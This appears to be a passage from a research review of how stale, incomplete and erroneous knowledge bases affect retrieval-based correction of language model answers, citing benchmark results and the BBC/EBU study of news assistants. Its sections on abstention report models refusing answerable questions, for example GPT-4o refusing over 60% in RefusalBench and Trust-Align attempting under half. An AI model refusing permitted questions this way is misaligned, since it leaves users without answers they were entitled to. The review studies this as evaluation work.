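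When a model already answers more questions correctly on its own, current documents correct fewer errors and stale documents can turn more right answers into wrong ones. A knowledge base that improved a system's answers two years ago could therefore make a newer model's answers worse, even if the share of stale pages hasn't changed.

### Old and new versions side by side

Most systems retrieve several passages, so they may retrieve both the current version and the old one. Ouyang and colleagues gave models one passage with the right answer and two irrelevant ones, then added one outdated passage. The prompts included the current date, each page's last-modified date, and an instruction to prefer the most current information. With the passages in order of relevance, the share of right answers fell from 93.0% to 80.8% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 77.2% to 53.7% for Qwen2.5 7B.

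The order of the passages had large and opposite effects on the two models. Listing the newest first raised the Llama model's score to 88.0% and lowered the Qwen model's to 40.8%. Listing the oldest first gave scores of 74.4% and 61.7%, respectively. No single order therefore suits every model.

Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, studied the same problem in agent memory, the store of facts that an AI agent builds up as it works. An agent might save the statement that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe, and later that he rides for TotalEnergies. The question "Which team does Sagan ride for now?" matches both statements. Murshed collected 892 Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020 and used 468 of them in the final test. Ordinary vector search ranked an outdated statement first for 53% of questions.

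The next table shows how often each method put the current statement first and how often Qwen2.5 14B answered correctly from the five statements it received. The last two methods look up the person or organisation named in the question and sort the matching statements by date.

| Method | Current statement first | Right answers, no years shown | Right answers, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search | 46.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
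| Vector search, top two sorted by date | 92.5% | 32.9% | 95.7% |
| Name lookup, old statements kept | 98.9% | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| Name lookup, old statements overwritten | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

The two name-lookup methods returned the same first statement for all 468 questions. Keeping the old statements further down the list lowered Qwen2.5 14B's score by more than 65 points and that of a second model, GLM-4.6, by almost 30. A developer who measured only whether the current statement came first would have rated the two methods equal.

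Sorting the top two statements by date doubled the share of current statements in first place but made the Qwen model's answers worse. When Murshed reversed the order of the list, sorting by date raised the model's score by 14 points instead of lowering it by 23, so the model apparently gave more weight to statements near the end. Showing the year of each statement removed nearly all of the differences, with almost no downside. However, the statements are single sentences from templates, and the latest one is always right, which makes the years unusually reliable.

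Newer reasoning models also cope fairly well with old pages when the pages have dates. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, gave GPT-5.4-mini real web pages on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. It answered 70.8% correctly from the necessary pages alone and 64.6% after they added outdated ones. Adding a mixture of outdated pages and pages that answered a slightly different question lowered this to 55.6%. Many of the latter were newer than the right page, so choosing the latest page no longer worked. (Accuracy fell much further with pages that were never true.)

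These losses are much smaller than those Ahmed and colleagues report, probably because the correct evidence was also available. An old document does the most harm when it is the only evidence or when nothing shows its age. Incorrect dates also reduce accuracy, which fell by 7.3 points when Hu and colleagues swapped the timestamps of the correct and outdated pages without changing the text.

### Searching the live web

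RealTime QA (2023) and FreshQA (2024) test whether systems keep up with a changing world by asking questions whose answers change, unlike KILT, whose answers date from its 2019 Wikipedia snapshot. People have to write and update these questions by hand, which limits their number. FreshQA has 600 questions, while Ouyang and colleagues produced 96,124 automatically by comparing Wikipedia snapshots.

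Hu and colleagues drew their 144 questions from FreshQA and two harder collections, InfoDeepSeek and SealQA, and compared models with and without web search:

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 16.0% |

Search helped every model tested, but the choice of search tool mattered. GPT-5.4 reached 70.1% with OpenAI's own search but only 36.1% with DuckDuckGo, which is lower than its score without search. Qwen3.8-27B, which knew much less to begin with, still gained 15 points with DuckDuckGo. This is consistent with poor search results hurting a strong model more than a weak one.

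Hu and colleagues checked whether each failed search had found the necessary evidence. They then had the model answer again from that evidence alone, and once more with the other pages added. If the model succeeded with the evidence alone but failed with the added pages, it had been distracted. Among the failures they reviewed, 88.9% of GPT-5.4's and all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's involved distraction or a misreading of the evidence, both of which occur after retrieval. Only about a quarter involved a bad query or a search that missed the evidence (some failures had both kinds of problem), so better search alone would leave many of these errors in place.

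The test itself was also partly out of date. Of the errors that Hu and colleagues found in the reference answers and their supporting pages, 76% arose because the correct answer had changed since it was recorded. In another 10%, the page no longer supported the answer.

### Ranking newer documents higher

The simplest remedy is to give newer documents a higher rank. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that averages a document's similarity to the query and its recency, then adds a small bonus:

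$$\text{score} = \frac{S + Y}{2} + \frac{M}{10}$$

Here $S$ is the similarity, and $Y$ is the document's year, scaled from 0 for the oldest in the index to 1 for the newest. $M$ is 1 if the text explicitly mentions that it replaces something and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the index runs from 2000 to 2025. Guidance from 2010 has a similarity of 0.80, and its replacement from 2020 has 0.75. Without any mention of replacement, the old document scores 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60 and the new one scores 0.375 + 0.40 = 0.775, so the new one ranks first. If someone swapped the two years when entering them, the old document scores 0.80 and the new one 0.575, so the old one ranks first by a wider margin.

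For each question, the index contained one current document and two outdated ones. The table shows the share of answers that were wrong before and after re-ranking:

| Field and model | Correct dates | No dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% → 54.0% | 67.0% → 66.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% → 61.0% | 75.0% → 71.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.9% → 56.3% | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% → 52.9% | 49.4% → 50.6% |

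With correct dates, re-ranking lowered the error rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, but more than half of the answers were still wrong. Judging by the percentages, these error rates seem to cover all 187 medical and legal questions, including those the models couldn't answer unaided, so they aren't comparable with the earlier overturn rates. Without dates, re-ranking helped little or not at all. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document in any of the four fields. In an earlier trial under ideal conditions, a rule that favoured recent documents cut overturned answers from 27 of 77 to zero for a Claude model, but Ahmed and colleagues don't treat that as a realistic estimate.

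Favouring recent pages can also push old pages that are still correct out of the top results. When Ouyang and colleagues lowered the scores of older pages, the share of questions with an outdated page in the top five fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a correct page there also fell, from 87% to 70%.

*Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) tested ranking documents with a recency bonus that halves after a fixed time. On records of software vulnerabilities, the bonus put the newest relevant item in the top ten for 60% of queries, while search by similarity alone did so for none. On a second collection the bonus worked every time, but only after its weight was tuned to that collection.

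Sorting by date also works less well for facts that change often. In Murshed's test, sorting the top two statements by date put the current one first for 96.7% of facts with two versions and 53.3% of facts with three or more. Sorting can't put the current version first if the search has left it out of the top two. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) adds that a model told to favour recent statements can still choose the wrong value.

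*Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) distinguishes a document's recency from its validity. Preferring recent documents only adjusts the ranking, whereas a superseded rule is no longer valid, however relevant it is. A 1990 court ruling that has never been overruled should rank above a recent blog post, but a ruling that a higher court overruled yesterday should no longer count as current law.

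### Overwriting old facts

Another remedy is to delete or replace the old statement when a new one arrives, so that the model is never given both. This can work well, but the system has to identify which statements concern the same fact. In Murshed's results, a simple name match was enough when every statement gave the subject's full name, and the current statement came first for 97.2% of questions. This fell to 16.9% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. Approximate name matching raised it to 71.4%, and applying the same matching to the question as well raised it to 83.1%.

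Overwriting also depends on statements arriving in the right order. Murshed shuffled either the timestamps or the order of arrival and measured how often the current statement still came first:

| Method | Clean data | Timestamps shuffled | Arrival order shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the top two by date | 92.5% | 48.4% | 92.5% |
| Overwrite with the latest arrival | 97.2% | 97.2% | 47.2% |
| Overwrite only if the new date is later | 97.2% | 48.8% | 97.2% |

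Each method depends on one reliable signal. When old reports arrived late for a tenth of the facts, the score for overwriting with the latest arrival fell from 97.2% to 87.5%. Such errors are hard to notice because the store then holds only the outdated statement, with nothing to contradict it.

Murshed also tested existing memory software on 150 facts, with Qwen2.5 14B answering the questions. Graphiti marked outdated facts correctly in 157 of 179 cases, but its default search didn't use the marks. Using them raised the share of right answers from 59.3% to 89.3%. A version of ERASE, a method that edits stored facts whenever a new one arrives, reached 98.0% when GLM-4.6 made the edits and 86.7% when the smaller Qwen model did. The Qwen model sometimes deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention. Deletion is also the wrong choice when the history matters, as in an audit.

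Some developers may prefer to leave outdated text unchanged and supply corrections alongside it. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, which answered from a saved copy of its internal representation of a text. When one correction accompanied the outdated copy, the model used it on about a third of the questions that required combining two facts. With 512 accumulated revisions, it used the right one less than a tenth of the time. Corrections that named the question worked more than nine times in ten, but the model accepted false values with the same wording almost as readily.

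### Recording when a fact was true

A knowledge base can also store a validity interval for each fact, with the dates it became true and stopped being true. These dates let the large models in the 50-item test switch almost every time. Storing them also keeps the old fact available for questions about the past.

Zerhoudi and colleagues built a system that creates these intervals automatically. Suppose a page from 2021 mentions that Ann Lee has been chief executive of a company since 2019. The system stores the fact with a start in 2019 and no end. If two independent sources later name a successor who took over in 2024, it ends Lee's interval in 2024. The system can then retrieve Lee for a question about 2022 but not for one about 2025. The two-source rule stops one mistaken page from replacing a true fact, but it also delays recording a real change that only one page has reported.

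They tested the system on questions about facts that change over time, drawn from Wikipedia's revision history:

| Method | Retrieved facts valid at the time asked about | Answers with conflicting facts | Needed facts in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passage search | 84.0% | 16.1% | 49.7% |
| Passages dated within 180 days | 92.1% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
| Validity intervals | 93.1% | 7.2% | 34.3% |

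Filtering by document date removed almost everything useful, which is strong evidence that a document's date is a poor substitute for a fact's. Validity intervals did much better, but in Zerhoudi and colleagues' results the share of needed facts retrieved fell from 49.7% to 34.3%, although they describe the improvement as coming with no loss of recall. Turning off the interval filter brought the share back to 46.1%, so the filter caused most of the loss.

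Missing start dates probably explain part of it. If a text doesn't mention when a fact began, the system uses the date of the document. It then can't use a 2015 page that names a chief executive to answer a question about 2013, even if the same person already had the job. When someone corrects a mistake on Wikipedia, the system may also treat the edit as a change in the world.

Validity intervals suit some collections much better than others. *TimelyRAG* (2026) notes that regulations often provide effective periods and amendment dates, but that dates are harder to obtain from documents without such conventions. Software manuals at least have version numbers. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that VersionRAG used them to answer 90% of questions correctly on a test of versioned documents, compared with 58% for plain RAG.

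According to *post-graph-rag* (2026), the text in most collections rarely states when a fact was true. The system it describes discards vague dates such as "later", on the grounds that a wrong date is worse than none, and relies mostly on the order of the documents. If two statements can't both be true, the one from the later document takes precedence. Someone still has to put the documents in the right order and list which kinds of statements can't both be true.

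## Experiments with incomplete and erroneous knowledge bases

A knowledge base with no outdated pages can still mislead a correction system, because it may lack the fact the system needs or may have recorded it incorrectly from the start.

### What a missing fact means

The closed-world assumption treats everything absent from a collection as false, while the open-world assumption leaves the question open. The closed-world assumption suits an airline's list of its own flights because the list is complete, so if it shows no departure at six in the morning, there is no such flight. An encyclopedia is never finished, so it calls for the open-world assumption. For example, a chemist may have children even if their Wikipedia article doesn't mention any.

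*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), a survey, also covers the intermediate option of treating only some parts of a knowledge base as complete. This would suit many professional sources. A verifier could reasonably assume that a guideline's table lists every dose the guideline recommends, and refute a claim that it recommends another. But if the verifier assumed that a scientist's Wikipedia article lists every award they have won, it would delete true claims about prizes the article omits.

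### Keep, drop or weaken

A correction system needs a policy for claims that its knowledge base neither supports nor refutes. RARR keeps them and FactCorrector tries to drop them. A system could also weaken them, as GPT-5.4 sometimes did with refuted claims in the cardiology audit.

Suppose a draft has 100 claims, 80 true and 20 false, and the knowledge base covers 70% of each. If checking and rewriting are perfect, the system confirms 56 true claims and corrects 14 false ones. The knowledge base has no evidence for or against the other 24 true claims and 6 false ones.

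| Policy | Firm true claims | Firm false claims | Weakened claims | Share of firm claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 94 | 6 | 0 | 70/100 |
| Drop | 70 | 0 | 0 | 70/70 |
| Weaken | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70/70 |

Dropping the uncovered claims removes four true claims for every false one. The last column approximates factual precision, which makes keeping the claims look much worse than it is, since 94% of the resulting text is true.

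More generally, let $t$ be the share of the draft's claims that are true, and let $c_T$ and $c_F$ be the shares of true and false claims that the knowledge base covers. The number of true claims lost for each false one removed is

$$\frac{t\,(1-c_T)}{(1-t)\,(1-c_F)}$$

If the knowledge base covers true and false claims equally well, the ratio of true to false claims lost by dropping those without evidence depends only on the quality of the draft. For a draft that is 95% true, dropping removes 19 true claims for each false one. But coverage may well differ, because some false claims, such as those about invented research papers, are especially likely to have no evidence. If the knowledge base covers 90% of the true claims in the original example and 40% of the false ones, dropping removes 8 true claims and 12 false ones, a much better ratio.

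Weakening claims removes none of them, but it makes 30 of them vaguer. A developer could also leave an uncovered claim unchanged and mark it as unsourced. This keeps all the information, but readers have to check the claim themselves.

### How much Wikidata leaves out

The 70% coverage in the example is made up, and real coverage is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of what is missing. Most attempts to measure it concern Wikidata, the structured database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia.

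One way to estimate how complete an entry is is to compare it with similar entries. *SQuIREL* (2026) describes a tool called Recoin, which finds the five most common properties that similar entries have and the entry lacks. If 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 30% of similar entries have those properties, the average is 60% and the entry's completeness is 40%. The score can't reveal a property that nearly all similar entries lack, or a person who has no entry at all. It can also penalise an entry for lacking a property that doesn't apply, such as a date of death for a living politician. The same problem affects an older finding, cited in *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016), that 69% to 99% of entries in popular knowledge bases lacked at least one property that others of their class had.

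Another approach is to extract a knowledge base from a language model and check how much of it is in Wikidata. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes a knowledge base of 6.1 million subjects extracted from GPT-4.1. Web searches could verify 85.3% of the subjects, but only 43% were in Wikidata, so at least 42% were verifiable but missing. In a later version, described in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026), 36.8% of 1,000 sampled subjects were missing from Wikidata, compared with 57% in v1.5. Most of the missing subjects in the later version were obscure, and some may not exist.

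These figures probably overstate the gap for ordinary questions, because the method moves on to less and less famous subjects. They still suggest that a verifier limited to Wikidata would often find nothing about an obscure subject. Filling the gaps with a model's own statements would introduce errors. Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues estimated in *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (2023) that GPT-3 could add 27 million facts to Wikidata at 90% precision, so about 2.7 million of them would be false. In GPTKB v1.5, 19.5% of the sampled facts were false.

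Wikidata's gaps aren't random either, because most volunteers edit a few subjects that interest them (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025). *Filling in the Blanks?*, their review of research on these gaps, covers 45 papers, of which only 19 came from a database search and the rest from following citations. Gender was the most studied gap, and the results were mixed. Wikidata has more male-dominated occupations than female-dominated ones, but one of the reviewed papers found that it reflects real-world gender diversity, while Wikipedia amplifies the bias.

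In a benchmark built on Wikidata, such as the T-REx part of KILT, a gap in the database can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. If Wikidata lists only one of the two universities where someone studied, a system that names the other gets no credit. Gaps also make it risky to create unanswerable questions from facts missing in Wikidata. KILT avoids that risk by including only answerable items, so it can't test how a system behaves when the evidence is missing.

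### Whether models stop when the evidence runs out

Other experiments do test this, by giving models passages that don't settle the question and counting how often they abstain, or decline to answer. Search software gives models little sign that the passages are inadequate because, as Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, a search by meaning always returns its best matches, even when the answer isn't in the collection.

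*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of passages sufficient if it contains what a reader needs to reach a plausible, definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition doesn't require the passages to be true, so a false passage can be sufficient.

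When the passages were insufficient, models still gave the right answer 35% to 62% of the time. They had learned some answers in training and guessed others, especially to yes-or-no questions, and sometimes the passages supplied the one step they were missing. Abstaining whenever the passages are insufficient would therefore discard many right answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined a sufficiency check with the model's confidence to decide when to abstain, which raised the share of right answers among those given by 2% to 10%.

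Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, set out to write questions that neither the passages nor the model's weights could answer. They used a wiki about the video game Minecraft as it stood on 31 March 2025, and wrote 300 questions about things that only later pages describe and 700 that the older pages could answer. One of the 300 was how many points of protection copper horse armor gives. The right answer is four, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages didn't contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval, made up an answer of eight. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor is "not a recognized item" and so gives no protection.

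The Qwen model made the closed-world mistake of treating a missing page as proof that the thing doesn't exist. Thakur and colleagues count such denials as failures. These are the averages for 27 models, some of them tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning:

| Retrieval | Admitted not knowing (unanswerable questions) | Accuracy (answerable questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 24.3% |
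| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further rounds of searching | 46.4% | 69.3% |

One search helped with both kinds of question. Further searching barely improved accuracy and made models less likely to report that information was missing, apparently because it returned more passages that were close to the topic but not about it. For example, GPT-OSS 120B at first declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after searching again it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. The extra searches also gave the models more text, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Larger and newer models were no better at reporting missing information, although larger models answered more questions correctly.

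Joren and colleagues seem to report the opposite effect. In their tests, retrieval lowered the abstention rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 84.1% to 52% and that of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100% to 18.6%. But these rates appear to cover all questions, including those that the retrieved passages answered, so some of the drop is the intended result of retrieval. The Minecraft rates cover only questions that should get no answer, so they are better evidence of whether models recognise when information is missing.

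### Passages that almost answer the question

Near matches are a problem even without repeated searching. If someone asks when the director of the film *Parasite* was born, the search might return one passage that names the director and another about the film's awards, but none that gives the director's birth date. Chen and colleagues gave 12 open models 300 sets of passages with this kind of gap and 300 complete sets, and told the models to reply "unanswerable" if the answer was missing. Depending on the model, they still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with a gap. The best of them, Phi-4, also refused 18.3% of the questions it could have answered from the passages. All 12 models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters.

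They also found that a careless test can make detecting unanswerable questions look easy. When the unanswerable questions in one dataset had nothing to do with the passage, a program that only counted shared words distinguished them from answerable ones 99.3% of the time. When people wrote the unanswerable questions about the passage, its accuracy was 57.3%, not far above chance.

Vague evidence can be worse than no evidence. *CLADE* (2026) describes tests with pages that gave only the general category of the answer, as if a page mentioned "an antibiotic" without naming the drug. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.8% of questions when the page had no information about the answer, but on only 55.3% when it gave the category. Two other small models also abstained less when given the category, and many of the extra answers were wrong. An editor correcting a model's output could likewise use a vague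 passage to justify inserting a precise detail that the passage doesn't contain.

### Models that abstain too much

A model that never answers would get a perfect score on unanswerable questions, so abstention rates on those questions mean little without the abstention rate on answerable ones. In the Minecraft test, Trust-Align 3B, a model trained to abstain, declined to answer 89.3% of the unanswerable questions but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The model it was trained from declined to answer 35.7% of the unanswerable questions.

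Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, found the same trade-off in larger models. They took 100 Natural Questions items that the leading models could answer, with their passages from KILT, and introduced defects such as a missing fact, a contradiction or an ambiguous name. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of those that were still answerable. The best refusal accuracy was 73.0% with one document and 47.4% on a separate set with several documents. These accuracies understate how often models refused when they should have, because a refusal counted only if the model also gave the right reason.

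Models can differ greatly in how often they abstain unnecessarily. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports average rates of 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that when every retrieved document was irrelevant, models tended to refuse questions they could have answered correctly.

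Most of these models are now old. The best evidence on newer ones comes from *EarthRecord* (2026), which uses a different kind of task, answering questions about changes in satellite images. Twelve of its questions can't be answered from the available data, and each model tried them three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of these 36 runs, but Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only five. GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36, but it also abstained in 38.8% of runs on answerable questions that required recognising something in an image, usually after very little searching. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained in 35 of the 36 runs and in only 4.2% of those on the answerable recognition questions. At least on this task, a current model can abstain on unanswerable questions without often abstaining on answerable ones, though not every current model does.

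### Abstaining when there is already a draft

Post-hoc correction always starts from an answer, usually a confident one, which can make a model less likely to abstain. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models received evidence that didn't settle the question. When the conversation already contained a confident answer from the assistant, Gemma's abstention rate was 31.9 points lower than without one, and gpt-oss's was 6.7 points lower. When a user insisted on a claim instead, gpt-oss's abstention rate was 41.3 points higher, possibly because the user was asking for confirmation that the evidence couldn't provide. A developer could try to avoid the problem by showing the verifier each claim in a new conversation, without the rest of the draft.

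Verifiers also have trouble with this verdict when they check claims made by people. AVeriTeC is a fact-checking contest in which systems look for evidence about real-world claims. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), no system in the contest's second edition scored above 0.1 on claims with too little or conflicting evidence. A system this weak at recognising missing evidence will label many unsupported claims as supported or refuted, so it can't reliably apply any policy for handling them.

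### False documents

If the system keeps unsupported claims, missing evidence leaves the draft unchanged, but a false document can make it worse. Researchers first studied this problem as a conflict between a passage and a model's parametric knowledge. *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) outlines the history. In 2021, Longpre and others swapped the names in passages and found that models relied too much on their parametric knowledge. By 2024, Xie and others had found that models either followed the passage or kept their own answer, depending on how the conflict was presented. Goyal and others found that training a model to follow instructions can make it worse at using passages. ClashEval, also from 2024, varied how far the passage departed from the model's own answer.

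Yang and colleagues tested what happens when errors run through a whole knowledge base. They started with 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Claude 3 Haiku turned each question into a short reference article that stated the right answer, and then wrote 12 damaged versions. There were four kinds of damage, each at three levels of severity:

- **False answer:** the article states a wrong option as the right one.
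- **Contradiction:** the article keeps the right answer and adds a statement that a different one is correct.
- **Number error:** a figure in the right answer gains, loses or swaps a digit.
- **Padding:** the article gains two or three off-topic sentences.

With the undamaged articles, this makes 182,546 documents. Five models each answered 700 questions under 15 conditions, for 52,500 answers in total. The prompt didn't warn them that documents might be wrong. In the table, the four kinds of damage are averaged over the three levels of severity:

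| Documents searched | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Clean | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| False answer | 52.2% | 74.7% | 50.4% | 29.9% | 27.2% |
| Contradiction | 51.0% | 89.2% | 65.0% | 42.1% | 31.7% |
| Number error | 92.2% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 92.5% | 88.6% |
| Padding | 98.2% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
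| All versions mixed | 82.4% | 95.0% | 91.3% | 81.6% | 74.7% |

The five models scored almost equally with clean documents but very differently with false ones. A model's unaided accuracy didn't predict how well it would resist false documents. Qwen3-32B answered more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.6 when unaided, but scored 45 points lower with false documents. Compared with their unaided scores, Qwen lost about 64% of its right answers and Opus about 5%. Opus did use the documents, since clean ones raised its score by 21 points, but it seems to have relied on them mainly where it had no firm answer of its own, which is close to what a good editor should do.

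Yang and colleagues emphasise the drops from the clean scores, which make small models look more fragile than they are. Llama's score fell by 71 points, but 56 of those were points it had gained from the clean documents. With false documents, it scored close to the 25% it would get by guessing.

The test with mixed documents was also milder than it may appear, because only three of the 13 versions of each article omitted the right answer, even though about 79% of the retrieved passages were damaged. A real knowledge base with the same share of damaged pages could do more harm if most of those pages stated falsehoods.

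More obvious contradictions did not always lower scores more. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.1% with moderate contradictions and about 56% with either subtle or obvious ones. However, the severity levels come from the instructions given to Claude 3 Haiku, and nobody checked whether people would rank them the same way.

The main limits are that the questions are multiple choice and the damage to the knowledge base is synthetic. The article for each question states the answer in almost the same form as the question, which real pages rarely do. One Claude model wrote all the false text, and two of the five models tested are also Claude models, so those two may have found it easier or harder to detect than other false text. MMLU questions are probably also in the models' training data, which would help the models resist false text more than they could on an unfamiliar subject. The differences between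 models are therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Real knowledge bases also contain errors, though far fewer than these. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) checked 700 random atomic claims from a 1 November 2024 snapshot of English Wikipedia for contradictions elsewhere in the encyclopedia. Its system, CLAIRE, searched for contrary evidence, looked up unfamiliar terms and distinguished between people with similar names. CLAIRE flagged 44 claims, and people confirmed 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample (99% interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The true rate is probably higher because CLAIRE must have missed some.

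The title of the French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier, for example, dates from 1515, but a table in another article puts its creation 23 years earlier, around the time of his birth. In a larger collection of 331 contradictions, more than half involved numbers, and 23% of the total were off by exactly one, often in a year.

The 3.3% measures contradictions, not errors. When two pages disagree, usually only one is wrong. About 11% of the contradictions in the larger collection came from different definitions of a term, so the two pages may both be defensible. But the figure leaves out errors that no other page contradicts.

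As with stale documents, errors in the source matter more when drafts are good. An editor that always follows a source with a 2% error rate greatly improves a draft in which 20% of claims are wrong, but not a draft in which 2% are wrong. An editor for good drafts therefore needs evidence that a passage is more reliable than the draft, such as a second page that supports the passage and wasn't copied from the first.

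Finding the contradictions automatically is still difficult. Given one contradicted claim and one consistent claim, CLAIRE ranks the contradicted one as more suspicious 75.1% of the time on the test set. It sometimes mistakes a rounded figure or a translated album title for a contradiction. It works better as an aid to people. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with it than with their usual tools. Correcting Wikipedia also helps the systems that later search it.

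Fact-checking benchmarks usually rely on their source being consistent, so that one good piece of evidence settles a claim. Semnani and colleagues tested this assumption on FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that also uses tables. Of the claims labelled as supported, 7.3% had contrary evidence elsewhere in Wikipedia, and annotators who started from a different page could have labelled them "refuted". A system that finds the contrary evidence and answers "refuted" is marked wrong, even though its verdict is defensible. In AmbigQA, a dataset derived from Natural Questions, 4.0% of the answers had the same problem.

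The experiments did not include KILT, but KILT uses FEVER and Natural Questions with an older snapshot of Wikipedia, so it probably has some of these conflicts too. This is another reason not to read much into small differences between the best KILT scores.

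## What studies of assistants in public use find

In a laboratory test, researchers choose the knowledge base and usually know which passage has the answer. With a public assistant, the developer controls the search, the web changes constantly, and outsiders see only the answer and its links. Several groups have tested these assistants anyway, mostly with questions about the news.

### The broadcasters' study

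*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In the study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The assistants answered between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and 271 journalists rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

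Of 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, and 81% had a problem of some kind. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. The last column of this table leaves out misquotations, which raise the overall figure for accuracy to 20%:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
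| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

Gemini accounts for much of the headline result. Without it, the share of answers with a significant problem falls to about 34%, and the share with a significant sourcing problem to 18%. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. It often wrote "according to" a broadcaster and then linked to a different outlet or to nothing. The prompts may have encouraged this, because each one asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Users who ask a question without that instruction might see fewer false attributions.

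Gemini's sourcing was poor, but its accuracy was not unusually poor. It had the fewest significant factual errors, though it had more minor ones than the other assistants.

The EBU and BBC describe outdated information as one of the most common accuracy problems, but the journalists had no separate category for it, so the ratings don't show how often it occurred. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in at least one answer, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Old pages caused some of the outdated answers. For example, Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. In other cases, the assistant misreported a current page.

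In one answer, Perplexity made the closed-world mistake. It found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions some broadcasters had added.

The broadcasters have a stake in the results. They want AI companies to credit and link to their work, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names stops journalists from favouring one product, but they could still be strict with all four.

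### Whether the products have improved

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. These figures may understate the progress, because the first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free ones. The questions also differed, with fewer about developing stories in the second round.

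The EBU and BBC tested the free version of ChatGPT when its default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced with GPT-5 by the time they published their results. In its press release, the EBU (2025) said that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures.

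More recent tests suggest that outdated answers remain a problem. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff marked repeated answers to 22 of these questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, but chatbots sometimes gave an old policy or figure as the current one. Several also described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

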